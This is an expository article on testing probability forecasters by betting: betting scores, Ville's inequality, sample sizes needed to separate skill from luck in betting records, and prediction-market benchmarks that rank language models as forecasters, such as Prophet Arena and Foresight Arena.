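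Cleo is the opposite case. She makes money on her 95% forecasts at any price below 0.60, as long as her stake is not too large.

A tester who sees only the winnings would rank Cleo above the forecaster who always says 50%. For some purposes that ranking would be right, because Cleo can tell risky days from safe ones. But someone who took her 95% literally, for example when deciding whether to hold a wedding outdoors, would be badly misled.

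### Testing a forecaster by betting

*Testing by betting* (Shafer, 2021) proposes a way to measure how strongly winnings count as evidence against the odds. It treats a probability claim as an offer to sell any bet at its fair price. A sceptic chooses a bet before the outcome is known, and her betting score is the factor by which the bet multiplied the money she risked. She can use play money, since the aim is only to make a point.

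His example resembles the Skeptic game described earlier, except that the weather forecaster chooses each day's forecast on a whim. If the sceptic turns $1 into $1,000 in a year or two, never risking more than she has, that is convincing evidence against the forecaster. She doesn't need a plan for the whole period, because she only has to place each bet before that day's weather.

This method relies on Ville's inequality (1939). If the odds are the true probabilities, a bettor who starts with 1 and can never go into debt has a probability of at most 1/20 of ever reaching 20, and at most 1/1,000 of ever reaching 1,000. To see why, suppose she stops as soon as she has 20. Fair bets leave her expected wealth at 1. If she had more than a 1/20 chance of reaching 20, her expected wealth would be above 1, because her wealth in the other cases is never negative.

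Suppose a sceptic suspects that it rains on only 60% of the days when Cleo says 95%. The sceptic places Kelly bets at Cleo's odds, which multiply her money by 0.60/0.95, or 0.63, on a wet day and by 0.40/0.05, or 8, on a dry one. If at least two of the first four days are dry, she ends the fourth day with more than 20 times her starting money. The probability of this is 1.4% if Cleo's 95% is right and 52% if the sceptic is right.

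The sceptic's best bet depends on what she thinks the true probability is. Shafer shows that every such bet implies an alternative probability, and that the betting score is the outcome's probability under the alternative divided by its probability under the forecast. If she believes the alternative, her bet is the Kelly bet from the section on stakes. A sceptic with a poor alternative can lose money even against bad forecasts, so a low betting score doesn't show that the forecasts were good.

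Statisticians more often report a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the hypothesis is true. Shafer points out that an ordinary test at the 5% level is also a bet. The researcher pays $1 and gets $20 if the result falls in a region chosen in advance, or nothing otherwise. A p-value of 0.001 is not equivalent to a betting score of 1,000, because only someone who knew the result beforehand could have placed that bet. *Comment on Glenn Shafer's "Testing by betting"* (Vovk, 2020) gives a rough conversion in which a p-value of 5% corresponds to a betting score of about 3.2 and a p-value of 1% to a score of 10. On that scale, a score of 20 is a more demanding standard than a p-value of 1%.

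The main practical advantage of a betting test is that the sceptic may check the results as often as she likes. In *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) simulated two equally accurate forecasters and compared them using a standard t-test at the 5% level. Checking after 150, 300, 450 and 600 forecasts, and stopping at the first significant difference, gave a false winner 12% of the time. Such early stopping is easy with forecasts because results arrive one by one, and it is tempting to stop when they look good.

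A sceptic can stop a betting test whenever she likes, but it needs more data than a test whose sample size is fixed in advance. If she has several theories, she can split her $1 between them and add up what is left, and the guarantee still holds. But if she gives each of 20 theories its own $1, one of them reaching $20 is not evidence against the forecasts, because she has risked $20 in all.

### Comparing two forecasters with bets

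Henzi and Ziegel adapted the method to test which of two forecasters is more accurate. By the Brier score, Ada's 30% is at least as good as Ben's 60% if the true probability is 45% or less, the midpoint of the two forecasts. Someone who doubts that Ada is better can therefore bet on rain at a price of 0.45, the same price at which Ada and Ben traded with each other in the earlier section. For the log score, the break-even price is slightly lower, at 0.447.

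The sceptic still has to decide how much to bet. In their main application, Henzi and Ziegel set her probability of rain three quarters of the way from the first forecast to the second, which is 52.5% here. Her bet then multiplies her money by 1.17 if it rains and by 0.86 if it doesn't. If Ada is at least as accurate as Ben every day, the sceptic's expected wealth never rises above 1, so Ville's inequality applies.

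The test used forecasts of rain at four European airports from 2007 to 2017. The statistical methods being tested turn the many runs of a weather model into a single probability. Half the data was used to fit the methods and the other half to compare them. The table compares a general-purpose method with a simplified version of one designed for rainfall, for forecasts one day ahead. The sceptic bets that the general-purpose method is better.

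| Airport | Brier score, general-purpose | Brier score, simplified rainfall method | Sceptic's final wealth, from 1 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels | 0.107 | 0.118 | 5 billion | 0.00001 |
| Frankfurt | 0.109 | 0.114 | 160 billion | 0.02 |
| London Heathrow | 0.135 | 0.139 | 15 | 0.13 |
| Zurich | 0.104 | 0.110 | 30,000 | 0.006 |

The wealth figures and the p-values test different hypotheses, which is why the wealth looks so large beside the p-values, especially for Frankfurt. The p-value tests whether the simplified method was at least as accurate on average. The sceptic bets against the much stronger claim that it was at least as accurate every day, so she can get rich by finding some days when it wasn't.

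Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, give an example of how misleading this can be. One forecaster is slightly better than the other every Sunday and much worse on the other six days. A test of the strong claim, that the second forecaster is always at least as good, will eventually reject it, even though the second is the better choice. Choe and Ramdas therefore built a version that tests the average and applied it to the same airports. At Frankfurt, where the sceptic had made 160 billion, they could conclude only that the general-purpose method had been better at some point, not that it was better on average.

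Their largest application compares FiveThirtyEight's forecasts with online bookmakers' closing odds, scaled to probabilities, for 25,165 American baseball games from 2010 to 2019. The bookmakers' average Brier score was better by 0.0006 to 0.0027, a 95% confidence interval that stays valid however often one checks the results. Betting against the hypothesis that FiveThirtyEight was at least as accurate earned a betting score of 2,979.

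The gap between the bookmakers and FiveThirtyEight was small. The bookmakers beat a constant forecast of 50% by about 0.009, and FiveThirtyEight achieved roughly four fifths of that improvement. A betting score measures how strong the evidence is, so even a tiny difference produces a large score over enough games.

The method works less well for longer-range forecasts. With forecasts for five days ahead, the sceptic has to place today's bet before the last four have paid out, so she cannot reinvest all her winnings. Henzi and Ziegel deal with this by keeping five pots of money, betting from each pot every fifth day, and averaging them. When they compared the full rainfall method with its simplified version at Zurich, the p-values were about equally strong at one day and five days ahead (0.0003 and 0.0002), but the sceptic's final wealth fell from 62 to 2.4.

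*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) faces the same problem with inflation forecasts. One of its remedies subtracts the largest possible loss on the unsettled bets from the sceptic's wealth in advance, which makes the test much less powerful. The darts bets also have this problem, because all bets on one game pay out together when it ends.

### Measuring calibration itself

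The baseball comparison doesn't show whether the bookmakers were better calibrated or knew more about the teams. To find out, the tester has to compare the stated probabilities directly with the outcomes.

Testers usually start with a reliability curve. They group the forecasts by stated probability and plot how often the event happened in each group against that probability. A calibrated forecaster's points lie near the diagonal, and points below it mean the stated probabilities were too high.

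The same groups give the three-part split of the Brier score from the first section. Let *w* be the share of all forecasts that fall in a group, *x* the probability stated in that group, *f* the frequency of the event there, and *c* the base rate, its frequency over all forecasts. Then

Brier score = Σ*w*(*x* − *f*)² − Σ*w*(*f* − *c*)² + *c*(1 − *c*)

The terms are, in order, the calibration error, the resolution and the base rate's score. The formula is exact when all the forecasts in a group are the same, but it leaves a small remainder when a group covers a range, such as 20% to 30%.

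The first two terms are also betting profits. If Cleo sets the odds and a bettor who knows the true frequencies uses gap stakes, the bettor's average profit is Cleo's calibration error, which is 0.049 a day, or 4.9 over the 100 days. If the odds are always the base rate, as Ada's are, the same bettor's average profit is the resolution of the groups. Ben's forecasts match the frequencies, so the 6.0 he made from Ada with gap stakes is his resolution of 0.060 times 100 days. A forecaster's winnings against a constant price therefore depend heavily on her resolution. When she sets the odds, her losses to a bettor who sees only her prices show her miscalibration.

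Reliability curves are noisy when the groups are small. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) plotted one for 178 contracts on the exchange Polymarket, divided into ten price bands. The largest gap was in the band from 0.20 to 0.30, where prices implied that 25% of the events would happen and only 12% did. That band had only 33 contracts, so the gap is just 1.7 standard errors, and the largest of ten gaps can easily be that large by chance. Across the six bands up to 0.55, prices implied that 60 of 160 events would happen, and 50 did. That difference is still less than two standard errors if the prices within each band were fairly similar.

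The calibration error is also biased upwards, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will have some gap between *x* and *f* in every group by chance. With ten groups and 178 forecasts, chance alone adds as much as 0.014 to the error, more than a quarter of Cleo's. Lai and colleagues show how to correct the Brier score for this noise when the true probabilities within each group can be treated as equal, and how to estimate the uncertainty of the result. If the probabilities vary within groups, the confidence intervals they give for comparing forecasts are still valid but tend to be too wide.

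A bettor who sees only the price can test calibration without anyone choosing the groups by hand. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) describes a test of this kind that Henzi and co-workers proposed in 2024. It fits a rising curve from stated probability to observed frequency on one part of the data. A sceptic who starts with 1 then bets on the rest of the data as though the curve were right. If the forecaster is calibrated, her expected wealth stays at 1 or below, and she has no benefit of hindsight because she learned the curve from other data. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, built tests for forecasts that give a whole probability distribution. In their simulations, these tests detected miscalibration about as well as older tests that require a fixed evaluation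 period.

A forecaster can also be well calibrated for years and then lose calibration, for example when a hospital starts treating a different kind of patient. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) monitors a model for this kind of change. It converts each new outcome into a p-value, and the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 as long as the model stays calibrated. The sceptic starts with no opinion about where they will fall, then bets that the next one will fall where earlier ones have clustered. Her wealth grows if a pattern appears. With this method, however, the p-values drift back towards an even spread after the change. The sceptic then has less and less to learn from, and a slow monitor may miss the change altogether.

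## How many bets it takes to tell skill from luck

Most published betting tests report an average profit, not the final wealth of a sceptic who bets against the forecasts. Whether luck could explain that profit depends on the prices, the stakes and the number of independent results bet on.

### The standard error of profit

A bettor who buys one contract at price *m* makes *y* − *m*. The price is fixed, so only the outcome varies. Its standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), or 0.5 for an event with an even chance. Over *n* independent bets at this price, the average profit per contract has a standard error of

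√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If she stakes £1 on each bet instead, she buys 1/*m* contracts, which multiplies both her profit and its standard error by 1/*m*. At a price of 0.50, the standard deviation of a £1 bet is about £1. At 0.05 it is about £4.40, because most bets lose £1 and a few win £19.

Researchers usually call an average profit significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens 5% of the time when there is no edge. The power of the test is the chance that it detects an edge that does exist. For 80% power, the expected profit has to be 2.80 standard errors. That is 1.96 to reach the threshold plus another 0.84, because bad luck costs the bettor more than 0.84 standard errors only one time in five. The square of 2.80 is 7.85, so the number of bets she needs is

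*n* = 7.85 × *p*(1 − *p*)/(*p* − *m*)²

The formula is the same for both kinds of stake, provided all the bets are at one price.

If the true probability is 0.52 and the price is 0.50, a bettor needs about 4,900 independent bets. The 2,500 bets in the earlier example with closing odds put a bettor with this edge two standard errors ahead on average, which gives her only about an even chance of passing the test.

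| Price | Bets needed to detect a 2-point edge | Bets needed to detect a 5% return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,300 | 62,000 |
| 0.20 | 3,400 | 13,000 |
| 0.50 | 4,900 | 3,100 |
| 0.80 | 2,900 | 660 |
| 0.90 | 1,400 | 200 |

The two columns differ because a 5% return corresponds to an edge of 4.5 points at a price of 0.90 but a quarter of a point at 0.05. A 5% return on long shots is therefore very little evidence of skill without tens of thousands of bets.

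A short betting record can hide a real edge or exaggerate it. After 1,000 bets at 0.50, a bettor with a 2-point edge has a 10% chance of having lost money and only a 24% chance of a significant profit. If her profit is significant, her measured edge is at least 3.1 points, which overstates her true edge by at least half.

### Profit compared with a difference in scores

A tester could compare the forecaster's Brier score with the market's on the same questions. Suppose again that the price is 0.50 and the true probability is 0.52, and that the forecaster says 52%. Her improvement in Brier score on each question equals her profit from a trade at 0.51, the midpoint of the two probabilities, as in the section on jointly set odds. Her edge at that price is one point instead of two, while the effect of luck is unchanged, so she needs four times as many questions, about 19,600. A test with the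 log score takes about as many.

The profit test needs fewer questions because it tests only whether the forecaster is on the right side of the price, not whether her forecast is closer to the truth than the price is. If she said 56% instead, she would still have an 80% chance of passing the profit test after 4,900 one-contract bets. But the price would then be closer to the truth than her forecast, and after 19,600 questions the Brier comparison would have an 80% chance of finding the market significantly better.

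One-contract profit has a smaller advantage over the Brier difference if the forecaster knows much more about some questions than others. Suppose her forecasts are exactly right and differ from a price of 0.50 by ten points on one question in ten and by one point on the rest. One-contract profit then needs about 5,400 questions and the Brier difference about 6,900. Gap stakes need only about 1,700, because they put most of the money on the questions where she knows most. Gap stakes help in this way only if her large gaps, unlike Cleo's, are justified.

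### When many bets share few results

The formula assumes independent bets, and few betting tests have as many independent results as bets. The darts models made 2,465 bets on 362 games, or 6.8 per game. If a group contains *k* bets and the profits on any two of them have a correlation of ρ, then

effective number of bets = *n*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5 within each game, the darts bets would be equivalent to about 630 independent bets, or 362 with a correlation of 1.

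Skill is harder to tell from luck in election betting, because one national swing can decide many contests. A trader who backs the same party in 13 states, with a correlation of 0.5 between the results, has the equivalent of 1.9 independent bets. At that correlation, adding more states would never raise the number above 2. Bets on different parties in different states would partly offset each other, so the equivalent number of bets depends on which party the trader backs in each state as well as on the number of states.

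Among people who traded on the 2024 elections, Crane and Strumpf looked at those with more than 100 trades who bought mostly one side. The prices these traders paid implied that 51.0% of their positions would win, and 59.6% did. That difference is 25.8 standard errors if every position counts as a separate result. But these traders had mostly bought the winning side of a single election, and Crane and Strumpf say that one election is not enough to distinguish the traders' result from luck.

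Jia and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Profit Rankings*, simulated Polymarket accounts and tested which of them had skill. When the test ignored the links between bets on related events, between 12.5% and 39.4% of the accounts it identified as skilled had no skill. A test that correctly accounted for these links reduced this to between 0.4% and 0.6%.

Even a very large number of bets doesn't solve the problem of telling skill from luck. In *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) calculated the return on 101 million Polymarket purchases at prices below 10 cents, assuming buyers held their contracts until settlement.

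| How the purchases count | Average return | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Every contract equally | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% |
| Every dollar equally | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% |
| Every group of related contracts equally | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% |

The same purchases show a loss, a larger but uncertain loss, or a gain, depending on how they are averaged. Groups with many contracts tended to have worse returns, as did those that attracted the most money. The interval for the larger loss is so wide that the 101 million purchases are about as informative as 3,400 independent bets of equal size at the average price of just over one cent. In sports alone, the return per dollar was +18%, with an interval from −75% to +111%.

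Unequal stakes reduce the effective sample size in the same way. If a bettor makes 99 bets of £1 and one of £100 at the same price, her total profit is about as uncertain as if she had spread the same money over four equal bets. The equivalent number of equal bets is the square of the total staked divided by the sum of the squared stakes. Even when stakes are equal, a few long shots can account for most of the variance. If she makes 90 bets of £1 at 0.50 and ten at 0.05, the ten long shots account for about two thirds of the variance of her total profit. If she instead buys one contract each time, they account for only 2%.

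### Trying many strategies and reporting the best

Suppose a researcher tests five models with four minimum returns, at the odds of three bookmakers, over five seasons. That gives 300 results. If none of the combinations has an edge and the odds are fair, seven or eight results will still show a significant profit on average. A reader who sees only the best result cannot tell whether it comes from a real edge or from luck.

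*Efficient Spread Betting Markets* (Vandenbruaene, De Ceuster and Annaert, 2022) reviews 628 tests of simple betting rules, such as always backing the home team, from 46 papers on spread betting. In spread betting, the bookmaker gives the weaker team a head start in points so that each side has about an even chance. A bettor usually stakes $11 to win $10, so she has to win 11 bets out of 21, or 52.4%, to break even. The review therefore compares each rule's success rate with 50%, to see whether the odds are biased, and with 52.4%, to see whether anyone could profit from the bias. A rule that won 55% of 1,000 bets would be 3.2 standard errors above 50% but only 1.7 above break-even.

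None of the reviewed papers had corrected for the number of rules tested. The Bonferroni correction, the strictest in common use, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. For 628 tests, it raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 3.95, or to 4.11 if researchers left half of their tests unpublished. This correction is too strict here because many of the rules overlap. For example, backing home underdogs who get 8.5 points is nearly the same bet as backing those who get 9. Vandenbruaene and colleagues therefore kept one version of each rule per competition, which left 85, and applied three different corrections. Every resulting threshold was 3 or more. They propose |*z*| > 3 as the standard for betting research, where *z* is the number of standard errors, and note that even 20 tests would justify it.

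Backing underdogs won more than half of the bets in 20 of 22 tests. Nine of these results differed significantly from 50% by the usual standard, but only one did by the stricter standard. Backing home underdogs in American professional football made a significant profit by the usual standard from 1973 to 1987, but the same bet won less than half the time in more recent periods. In one study, home underdogs covered the spread in more than 70% of playoff games, but other researchers found that the playoff advantage for home teams disappeared in larger and later samples.

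By the stricter standard, none of the 628 tests showed a significant profit after the bookmaker's cut. The most profitable rules also tended to have the smallest samples, as we would expect if their profits came from luck. The odds contained some real biases, such as one in favour of underdogs, but they were too small to cover the bookmaker's cut.

A higher threshold makes real edges harder to find. At |*z*| > 3, a bettor with a 2-point edge at a price of 0.50 needs about 9,200 bets for 80% power instead of 4,900. A search of 1,000 unrelated rules with no edge still has a 74% chance of finding at least one with a profit of more than 3 standard errors. It is safer to choose the rule on one set of events and bet on another, although a researcher who keeps going back to the second set loses that protection.

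### Skill and luck on Polymarket

Traders' results on an exchange can mislead in the same way, because the best of a million traders will have an impressive record even if they are all guessing. In *Prediction Market Accuracy* (2026), Gómez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung examined 1.72 million Polymarket accounts, which traded $13.76 billion between 2023 and 2025.

*Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes a test that replays an account's history 10,000 times. Each replay keeps the same contracts, prices, amounts and times, but randomly chooses whether the account bought or sold. It makes one choice per event, so that linked bets such as "Trump wins" and "Harris loses" switch together. An account counts as skilled if its real profit falls in the top 5% of the replays.

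| Group | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Skilled winners | 3.14% |
| Lucky winners | 29.0% |
| Unlucky losers | 61.4% |
| Unskilled losers | 6.4% |
| Market makers | 0.1% |

The skilled winners and the market makers, who profit by posting offers, together took more than 30% of the gains, and the lucky winners took the rest. The Jerusalem Post reports that only 12% of the accounts with the largest profits passed the test, and that about 60% of the lucky winners lost money on a separate set of events.

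If nobody had any skill, a test at this level could still pass up to 5% of accounts, so the 3.14% that passed are little evidence of skill by themselves. Stronger evidence is that 44% of the accounts that passed on one set of events passed again on another. The researchers put the corresponding figure for mutual fund managers at about 10%. In *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, an article on this work, Gomez-Cram writes that about 3% of accounts earn profits persistently. That claim is somewhat stronger than the result supports, since more than half of the accounts that passed the first time failed the second, though some may have failed only because they had fewer events to be tested on.

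The test also has a weakness, if it works exactly as Nechepurenko describes. Reversing a bet turns a profit into an equal loss, so the replays treat the two as equally likely. That is reasonable at a price of 0.50 but not at 0.95. Someone who buys one contract at a fair price of 0.95 on each of ten unrelated events has no edge, but wins all ten bets 60% of the time. Only one replay in 1,024 would do as well, so the test would class her as skilled. If she always buys favourites, she may well pass the test again on the second set of events. This could account for some of the 44%. It is a weaker explanation for the finding that the skilled accounts' trades predicted the next movement in prices, because the price of a fairly priced favourite does not change on average.

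Nechepurenko adds that the test doesn't show where a bettor's skill comes from. A bettor who reads injury news quickly and an official who trades on secrets can both pass. The test also can't establish skill from a single event. Three accounts made large bets on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, shortly before American forces seized him in January 2026. Nechepurenko treats them as suspicious, but the test classes them as lucky winners.

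Other work on Polymarket finds less skill, or weaker evidence of it. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) splits betting profit into two parts, one from betting on whether an event will happen and one from betting on when. Of 13,241 accounts with enough bets to test, 7.8% made a statistically significant profit from timing. After allowing for luck, the study estimates that 1.4% to 3.8% had skill at timing and almost none had skill at predicting whether the event would happen. Of the accounts selected using their earlier bets, 22.5% had significant results on later bets, compared with 9.0% of the others.

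Jia and Sun found that accounts that made money one week had 2.63 times the odds of making money the next. But when they left out accounts with no profit or loss in the previous week, that week's result barely improved forecasts of the next week's (Brier score 0.2459, against 0.2480 for the base rate). Akey, Grégoire and colleagues also found modest persistence from month to month on Polymarket, but caution that it may come from how accounts enter the sample, not from skill.

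### Simulated and real returns

Even a profit that passes these tests may be impossible to earn. Kalshi charges takers a fee of 1.75 cents on a contract priced at 50 cents. That fee cuts a 2-point edge to a quarter of a point and raises the number of bets needed to detect it from 4,900 to more than 300,000. If a trader's own buying raises her average price by one cent, this price impact halves a 2-point edge and quadruples the number of bets she needs.

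In October 2026, Jia and Sun tried copying the trades of successful Polymarket accounts, once with simulated money and once with real money. The simulation used the offers available at the time and included fees. It filled only 283 of its 713 orders, because too few contracts were available within the price limits of the other 430. A simulation that assumed every order would be filled would have included those 430 trades, which nobody could have made at those prices.

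The simulated account staked $693 and made about $44. One trade on the cryptocurrency ether earned $56, and without it the account would have lost about $12. The real account missed that trade because of a check on the data. It made 20 purchases of about $1 each and lost $3. The two accounts lost almost the same amount on the 18 completed trades they both made, so the simulation modeled costs realistically. Their overall results differed because they made different trades and staked different amounts.

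The real account usually paid more than the trader it copied, by an average of 0.6 cents per contract, and typically took about two minutes to complete a purchase. The extra 0.6 cents would take away almost a third of a 2-point edge. The gap would probably be wider with larger stakes, because the copied trader has often already bought the cheapest contracts.

A bookmaker may stop a bettor before she has placed enough bets to tell skill from luck. In *Beating the bookies with their own numbers* (2017), Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner report that their football betting strategy made money in a ten-year simulation and then for five months with real stakes, until bookmakers began to restrict their accounts. After 300 bets at even odds, the standard error of the average return is 5.8%, so a bettor with a true return of 5% who is stopped at that point has little chance of a significant result. If she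 may stake only £5 a time, a 5% return over 3,100 bets comes to about £780.

### What a betting result should report

- The number of bets, the number of separate events that settled them, and a standard error that treats bets on the same or linked events as a group.
- Where each price came from, when it was available compared with the forecast, and how much a bettor could have staked at that price.
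- The staking rule, including any minimum expected return and whether the winnings were reinvested.
- Profit before and after fees or the bookmaker's margin.
- Profit without the most profitable event.
- Every model, threshold, bookmaker and season tried, and which of them the researcher chose before seeing the results.
- The Brier and log scores of both the forecasts and the market prices on all the questions, including those on which the forecaster placed no bet.

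## Language models ranked by prediction-market returns

Researchers now test large language models as forecasters. Exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket suit these tests because they list thousands of open questions, each with a price, whose answers cannot yet be in a model's training data. Many tests report trading returns as well as Brier scores. A Brier score depends partly on how hard the questions are, while a model should make money only if its forecasts contain information that the price doesn't reflect. But the return also depends on the rule for turning probabilities into bets, which differs from test to test.

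### Prophet Arena

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a benchmark that collects 20 events from Kalshi every day. An event can contain many yes-or-no markets, such as one for each team that could win a basketball championship. The published results cover 1,367 events that settled before 11 October 2025, about three quarters of them in sport. These events contain 72,136 markets, or about 53 each. A separate AI model searches the web, and every tested model receives the same articles and Kalshi prices before it gives a probability for each market. The researchers leave out forecasts from the last three hours, when prices reflect news faster than the models do.

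The return comes from a simulated trader who puts $1 on every market. She divides the model's probability of Yes by the price of Yes, does the same for No, and buys the side with the higher ratio. A return of 1 means she got her stake back.

This rule requires the trader to bet. In the Kalshi inflation market described earlier, YES cost 32 cents and NO cost 72 cents. If a model forecasts a 30% chance of YES, the expected return on each dollar bet is 94 cents for YES and 97 cents for NO, so the trader buys NO even though the forecast implies an expected loss.

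The benchmark includes a market baseline, an imaginary forecaster that repeats the market's probability after scaling the two prices to sum to 1. It had a Brier score of 0.187 and a return of 0.899. Scaling makes the two ratios equal. In the inflation market the baseline says 30.8%, and both ratios are 0.96. The main formula gives ties to Yes, so, apart from rounding, the baseline buys Yes in every market and pays the margin every time. (An appendix gives ties to No, which fits a loss of 10% less well.)

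Long shots probably account for much of the loss. Most of the 53 markets in a typical event end in No, so the baseline spends most of its dollars on cheap Yes contracts. If Yes costs 3 cents, No costs 99 cents and the true chance is 2%, the two prices add up to only 2% more than $1, but a dollar spent on Yes returns 67 cents on average. A model could therefore beat the baseline's return just by choosing No more often.

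The table shows eight of the 24 entries in the full ranking, which covers 23 models or model settings and the baseline. Ranks are in brackets, and the ± figures give 95% confidence intervals. Calibration error here is the average absolute gap between forecast probability and observed frequency across ten probability bands.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Return per $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
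| GPT-5, high effort (OpenAI) | 0.184 (1) | 0.042 (4) | 0.943 ± 0.042 (6) |
| Market baseline | 0.187 (3) | 0.069 (19) | 0.899 ± 0.043 (10) |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 0.188 (5) | 0.030 (1) | 0.959 ± 0.109 (5) |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 0.189 (6) | 0.043 (5) | 0.864 ± 0.052 (21) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 0.193 (10) | 0.054 (11) | 0.982 ± 0.093 (1) |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 0.198 (16) | 0.058 (12) | 0.970 ± 0.104 (2) |
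| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 0.219 (20) | 0.060 (13) | 0.805 ± 0.040 (24) |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 0.303 (24) | 0.165 (24) | 0.884 ± 0.058 (14) |

A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Across all 24 entries, the rank correlation is 0.77 between the Brier score and the calibration error, but only 0.17 between the Brier score and the return.

### Why the three rankings disagree

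The market baseline ranks third by Brier score but 19th by calibration error. The Brier score also rewards resolution, and the prices separated likely events from unlikely ones well enough to make up for being about seven points off on average. The weighting differs too, because the Brier score counts each event equally, however many markets it has, while the calibration error counts each market equally.

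Noise explains much of the disagreement about returns. One winning long shot raises the average return and widens its confidence interval. Seven of the 24 entries have intervals of ±0.09 or wider, including the five with the highest returns. Claude Opus 4.1 came first, but the interval around its Brier score is three times as wide as GPT-5's, which suggests it forecast far fewer events. Some of its lead may therefore come from having different questions. Of the other models, only Llama 4 Scout has a return clearly below GPT-5's.

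Yang and colleagues write that the leading commercial models consistently beat the baseline on calibration and return. But two of the four they highlight, Grok 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, had lower returns than the baseline.

The staking rule explains why DeepSeek-R1 could earn more than Grok 4. DeepSeek-R1's Brier score of 0.303 is worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always forecasting 50%. But the trader stakes $1 however far the forecast is from the market price, so an extreme forecast loses no more money than a mild one on the same side, as with Cleo's one-contract bets.

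A small difference between a model's forecast and the price decides which side the trader buys. In the markets that ended in Yes, most models had given lower probabilities than the price, especially when the price was near 1. Suppose the true chance and the price are both 90% and a cautious model says 85%. The model's expected Brier score is only 0.0025 worse than the market's, but the trader buys No, and if No costs 11 cents she gets back an average of 91 cents per dollar. If a model is always slightly more cautious than the price, a trader who follows it buys the long shot every time and can lose a lot of money, even though the model's Brier score nearly matches the market's.

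The researchers also rank the models by Sharpe ratio, which divides average profit by its standard deviation, to allow for noisy returns. The ratio doesn't work when every entry loses money. An average loss of 10 cents gives a ratio of −0.10 if the standard deviation is $1 and −0.025 if it is $4, so the more erratic trader looks better.

### Scoring the edge over the price

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, argue that trading profit reflects timing, stake size and appetite for risk as well as accuracy. In their benchmark, AI agents forecast the answers to Polymarket questions without placing bets. Each agent records a coded version of its forecasts on a public blockchain before a deadline and reveals them afterwards, so it can't revise them or copy a rival's.

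The Alpha Score is the market's Brier score minus the agent's, with the midpoint of Polymarket's buying and selling prices at the deadline as the market's forecast. On a single question this is (*y* − *m*)² − (*y* − *b*)², which equals the profit from the midpoint bet in the section on jointly set odds. An agent that copies the midpoint price scores zero.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov state that the Alpha Score is strictly proper. This follows from the Brier score being strictly proper, as long as the agent cannot influence the price. An agent with enough money could push Polymarket's price the wrong way just before the deadline and raise its own score, although the benchmark's preference for heavily traded markets makes this expensive.

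Multiplying out the squares leaves *m*² − *b*² + 2(*b* − *m*)*y*. Only *y* is random, so the variance of the score on one question is

4*p*(1 − *p*)(*b* − *m*)²

From this they calculate how many questions a test needs for an 80% chance of detecting an edge, assuming a one-sided test at the 5% level, a true probability of 50% and forecasts 15 percentage points from the price.

| Average edge in Brier score | Questions needed, gap fixed at 15 points | Questions needed if the forecasts are exactly right |
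|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,392 | about 620 |
| 0.02 | 348 | about 310 |
| 0.03 | 155 | about 210 |

The last column follows from the same formula. When forecasts are exactly right, the edge equals the squared gap, so a 15-point gap gives an edge of 0.0225. In the first row, the fixed gap means the model overshoots, because the true probability is only about 11 points from the price.

Both columns assume that the questions are independent. Each planned round of the benchmark has seven popular markets, and several of these could depend on the same news. With a correlation of 0.5 within each round, 348 questions would be equivalent to only 87 independent ones.

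The published leaderboard is a simulation. According to the introduction, all the numbers come from blockchain records, but according to the results section, a computer generated them and the model names are placeholders. Claude Opus 4.5's first place is therefore no evidence about that model. The simulation does illustrate that several hundred forecasts can be too few to detect a small edge. Three simulated forecasters with access to the true probabilities gained edges of 0.003 to 0.005, but none of these was statistically significant after about 350 forecasts each.

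### One set of forecasts under five trading rules

In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed an archive of bets that their AI agent, Raven, had proposed on Polymarket. They applied five betting rules to the same prices and probability forecasts, and valued bets on unsettled markets at the current price.

| Rule | Bets | Total staked | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every forecast above the price | 58 | $580 | −10.7% |
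| Stake in dollars proportional to the gap | 58 | $580 | −55.5% |
| $10 if the gap is more than 5 points | 48 | $480 | −9.3% |
| $10 after Raven's filters | 42 | $420 | −4.7% |
| Raven's filters and capped quarter-Kelly stakes | 42 | $820 | +15.9% |

The filters reject bets with old prices, low stated confidence, too few contracts on offer or too much money already on the same event. The last two rules place the same 42 bets and differ only in the stakes. For the same gap, a Kelly stake is larger on a favourite than on a long shot. A 10-point gap gets 4.5 times as much money at a price of 0.80 as at 0.10.

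The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than always forecasting 50%. The 15.9% profit is therefore very weak evidence about whether the model can forecast, and with 42 bets it is also weak evidence about the trading rule. Raven also traded real money on Polymarket in a small account, which was up $53.92 after 20 predictions, with $251 still in open positions.

*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (July 2026) derives betting stakes from scoring rules and tests them on thousands of AI forecasts. For the Brier score, these are gap stakes, with no bet when the forecast lies between the buying and selling prices. In the tests, only stakes derived from scoring rules reliably turned accuracy into profit, and different models did best with different scores.

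The paper also gives an example in which Kelly stakes lose money even though the forecast beats the market on the Brier score. Three outcomes have prices of 80%, 10% and 10%, the forecast is 64%, 32% and 4%, and the true chances are 10%, 10% and 80%. The Kelly bettor loses 28% on average. But Kelly stakes follow the log score, and the forecast's log score is worse than the market's.

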